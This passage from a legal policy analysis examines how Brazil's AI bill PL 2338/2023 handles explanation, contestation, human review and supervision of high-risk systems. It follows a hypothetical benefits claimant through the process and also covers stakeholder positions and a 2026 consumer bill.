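| The system's logic, and the meaning and expected consequences of the decision | The system adds up the income of everyone in a household |
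| How far the system contributed to the decision | Whether an official looked at her file |
| The data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weighting | Her brother's wages put her over the limit, and the household record was a year old |
| How to contest the decision | Where to send an objection |
| The possibility of requesting human intervention | That she could ask for an official to reconsider |

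The agency would have had to answer free of charge within 15 days, which it could extend once by another 15 if the case was complex.

In the final text, translated by Campos Thomaz, Article 6 replaces the list with "sufficient, adequate and intelligible information" and leaves the details to regulation. Article 7 keeps the process free and requires simple language, but replaces the deadline with a "reasonable" time that depends on the system's complexity and the number of AI agents involved.

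The agency might now reply only that her household income is above the limit. She would understand that but not learn whose income the system had counted, so she could easily miss the mistake. She could argue that the reply was not "sufficient", since Article 7 requires an explanation that helps her understand the result. Until the regulation exists, whoever decided that dispute would have little guidance.

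There is a case for some flexibility, because the weighting of criteria helps explain a benefit decision but may explain very little about why a self-driving car braked too late. Gomes could have allowed for this by keeping the five items as a minimum and letting regulators adjust them for particular uses.

Regulators can also create a simplified procedure for explanations that takes into account the size of the AI agent. CGI.br, the committee that brings together government, business, researchers and civil society to guide internet policy in Brazil, supports lighter duties for small firms in general. But size seems a poor guide here, because the claimant needs to know why she lost the money just as much if a start-up wrote the software as if a multinational did.

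The final text also makes the explanation subject to commercial and industrial secrecy, an exception that was not in the jurists' Article 8. This should not stop the agency from telling her which household record it used, because her own data and the income limit can hardly count as a vendor's secrets. The exception is more likely to matter if the agency uses a fraud-detection model and the vendor refuses to reveal which factors the model uses. Article 18 requires developers to give deployers the information deployers need to meet their duties, but this requirement is also subject to secrecy. The rights chapter has no equivalent of the LGPD rule that lets the data protection authority audit an organisation that withholds information on grounds of secrecy.

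### Objecting

The jurists' Article 9 gave people the right to contest a result and request a review. It also let them correct incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data, and ask for the removal of unnecessary or excessive data. The final text has one short clause giving people the right to contest decisions, recommendations or predictions and to request their review.

The claimant with the outdated household record loses little, because the LGPD already lets people correct their data and Article 5 of the final text expressly preserves their rights under that law.

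She would lose more if the record were right but the system drew a bad conclusion from it, such as inferring from her neighbourhood and phone model that she had undeclared income. Correcting the data would not help, because she does live there and own that phone. The jurists' Article 9 allowed people to contest results that rested on unreasonable inferences, including inferences from inadequate data or statistically unreliable methods, and results that took too little account of the individual.

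She could still make the same argument under the final text, since its clause lists no grounds and therefore does not exclude any. But the agency could answer that the system had worked as designed, and she would have no specific rule to cite. Neither text sets a deadline for answering an objection.

### Asking for a person to decide

As under the LGPD, a right to request a review does not by itself guarantee that a human will conduct it, so both texts deal with human review separately.

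In the final text, the right to human review covers only "decisions", although people can also contest recommendations and predictions. The jurists' Article 10 covered all three. The difference could matter if the system gave the claimant a fraud score and an official refused her claim because of it. The agency might say that a person had already made the decision. She could contest the score, but it is less clear that she could demand that a person re-examine it.

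The jurists allowed an organisation to refuse human review only if it was impossible. The organisation then had to reanalyse the decision in another effective way, consider the person's arguments and repair any damage. The final text has no express exception of this kind, but it grants human review "taking into account the context, risk and state of the art of technological development". It does not specify what must happen if these considerations count against a review, although those responsible for high-risk systems must always take "effective and proportionate measures".

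In the jurists' draft, the phrase "state of the art" qualified the general right to human participation. In the final text, it qualifies the rights to explanation, contestation and human review, and is defined as reasonable and available technical means, based on scientific evidence and established good practice.

This limit makes the most sense for explanations, since some models are hard for even their developers to interpret. It could also work in the claimant's favour. If other agencies used systems that could show which income they had counted, her agency could not easily use the limitations of the system it had bought as an excuse. The limit makes less sense for human review, which mainly requires staff and time. Whatever the state of the art, an official could check her file and find out by phone that her brother had moved.

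Because she is dealing with a public body, the claimant can also rely on Article 23's guarantee of human explanation and review, which is probably stronger. The competent public official must provide "facilitated and effective" access, and the article does not mention the state of the art. It also applies to companies that manage or carry out public services. The central authority would set an adaptation period for systems already in use when the law is published.

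If a private employer dismisses a worker on an AI system's advice, the worker can rely only on Article 6. An earlier version of the bill separately guaranteed human review of automated decisions in Article 58, on protections for workers, but a revision removed that guarantee and most of the article's other rules, according to Brasil de Fato. A Senate amendment, Senado Federal's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed guaranteeing human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments. It cited a hiring system that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Article 6 covers dismissals because they are on the high-risk list, but its protection is subject to qualifications that an unconditional rule in Article 58 would have avoided.

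### Human supervision

Human supervision, under Article 8 of the final text, is meant to prevent harm whether or not anyone makes the complaint that would start a human review. Supervisors must be able to understand and interpret a high-risk system, make decisions about it and intervene. At the benefits agency, they might notice that refusals had doubled after an update to the household records, and stop the system before it processed the claimant's application.

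Article 8 waives supervision if it is demonstrably impossible or would involve "disproportionate effort". The organisation must then adopt effective alternative measures. The text does not define disproportionate effort, so an organisation might argue that supervisors' salaries alone were too high. It is also unclear whether "demonstrably" applies to disproportionate effort or only to impossibility.

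The waiver does not cover human review. An agency with no continuing supervision of its system would still owe the claimant a review of her case, though it might struggle to do it well if nobody on its staff understood the system.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

The jurists' Article 11 gave a human the final say on decisions that were hard to reverse or could endanger life or safety. If losing the benefit would lead to the claimant's eviction, she could have argued that an official should have decided her case from the start, without her asking.

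The final text has no equivalent in its chapters on rights and risk, or in its rules for high-risk systems and public bodies. Some related provisions remain. Article 8 prioritizes managing irreversible impacts, and Article 13 prohibits autonomous weapons and requires an official to check matches made by live biometric identification in public spaces. None of these would give a benefit claimant or a hospital patient a human decision in advance.

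Taken literally, the jurists' wording would have required human involvement even for the fast electrical protection equipment that Gomes cited in his June report. An exception for emergencies would have solved this practical problem without affecting benefit claims, which agencies rarely have to decide so quickly.

### Whether to allow systems that nobody can explain

Coalizão Direitos na Rede opposes letting the state of the art limit all the Article 6 rights. It quotes a technical note in which two civil society organisations, Ação Educativa and ABONG, argued that a system is unfit for use if its developers and users cannot provide even a minimal explanation. The coalition asks the deputies to delete the general state-of-the-art clause. It also proposes rewriting Article 8 so that a high-risk system could not go on the market if human supervision was impossible or required disproportionate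 effort.

The argument about explanation is persuasive for welfare benefits. An agency can check income against a limit with simple software or with staff, so it has little reason to use a system it cannot explain. The argument is harder to apply to medicine, where an opaque model might detect tumours that doctors miss. Much depends on what counts as a minimal explanation, which the coalition does not define. If a hospital could meet the requirement by showing the suspicious area on a scan and the model's error rate, the requirement would rule out few useful systems.

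The coalition's proposal on supervision is stricter than it needs to be. The final text lets an organisation use effective alternatives when supervision would be disproportionately hard, but the coalition would keep the system off the market even if those alternatives worked. The proposal would not necessarily rule out fast safety equipment, though, because engineers can monitor a device and switch it off without approving each action. The coalition is also somewhat inconsistent about the phrase "state of the art", which it objects to as a general limit but uses in its own proposed right to human participation.

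*Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a study of the bill by FIEMG, the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, argues that reserving the right to human review for systems with a greater impact is justified because offering it for every automated decision could be expensive and complex. The study also acknowledges that a system outside the high-risk category can significantly affect people, who may then have weaker protection.

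FIEMG gives no figures for the cost. An agency that refused 100,000 applications would have to review only those whose applicants asked for it. The argument supports limiting these rights to high-risk systems, as the bill already does, but it is not a reason to give organisations that use those systems further exceptions.

Before the Senate vote, the software industry association ABES (2024) took a similar position on scope, asking for the law to cover only high-risk systems, prohibited uses and general-purpose models. This would have removed the Article 5 rights for many ordinary systems but kept explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk ones. ABES gave four examples of problems in the bill, none of which concerned Article 6: copyright limits on training, the treatment of generative AI, risks to freedom of expression, and rules aimed at the technology instead of its uses.

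Neither organisation defends the trade-secret exception in its discussion of these points, and the coalition does not object to it. One could argue that a full account of a fraud model would help fraudsters avoid it or competitors copy it. That would justify withholding some details of the model, but not the facts the system used about a particular person.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes giving people affected by high-risk systems a fourth right, to take part in assessments of a system's risk and impact. It leaves the secrecy clause and the state-of-the-art limits unchanged. Organisations could exercise the new right on people's behalf, and those carrying out an assessment would have to invite vulnerable groups. A claimants' association might then have warned the agency that its household records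 were out of date, which could have prevented the refusal. The other three rights help the claimant only after the refusal, but they would still be needed because the people assessing a system cannot predict every mistake.

### Regulators and courts

If the agency ignores the claimant, she can go to the competent administrative body or to court. Article 11 of the final text allows people to defend their rights individually or collectively, as the jurists' Article 6 did. A collective action could be more useful, since old household records would probably have affected many families, few of whom could afford to sue on their own.

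She may struggle to tell which regulator to approach, and the one responsible for social assistance might be closely connected to the agency that refused her. The central authority would coordinate the system and, together with the sectoral authorities, issue guidelines on how people exercise their rights. CGI.br supports giving this role to the ANPD, the data protection authority, which already supervises compliance with the LGPD.

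The agency might also deny that its system is high-risk. CGI.br considers it contradictory to base a law on risk and then make the preliminary assessment optional. It recommends a compulsory but simple check, in which an organisation compares its system with the uses listed in the law, perhaps using a regulator's template. Article 23 already requires public bodies to publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems, but this duty is of little use if an agency has never done one.

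No article in the rights chapter requires the agency to pay the claimant while it reconsiders her case. She could ask a court for an urgent order under ordinary procedural law. Without one, she could go months without the money, because the bill gives the agency a "reasonable time" to provide the explanation and sets no deadline for answering her objection.

### The consumer bill of June 2026

The separate bill on consumers and AI, which a Chamber committee approved on 23 June 2026, would give consumers a simpler right to human review. The text, a substitute by the deputy David Soares, combines three earlier bills. TeleSíntese reports that consumers could ask a company which criteria it used in an automated decision, appeal the decision, and request a review by a person. Trade secrets would limit what the company had to disclose about the criteria, as in PL 2338/2023.

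These rights do not appear to depend on a risk category, since TeleSíntese mentions none in its account of them. It gives credit analysis and support for medical diagnosis as examples of automated decisions. A borrower rejected by a credit-scoring system could therefore gain the human review that PL 2338/2023 does not offer. The shopper who was denied a refund by a shop's AI tool would probably gain it too.

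The outcome would be less clear if an employee had approved the result. A tool that supports a diagnosis normally leaves the decision to a doctor, which suggests a broad reading, but a company could argue that a decision is no longer automated once a person has signed it. The benefit claimant would probably have to rely on PL 2338/2023 in any case, because someone who applies for public assistance is not usually a consumer.
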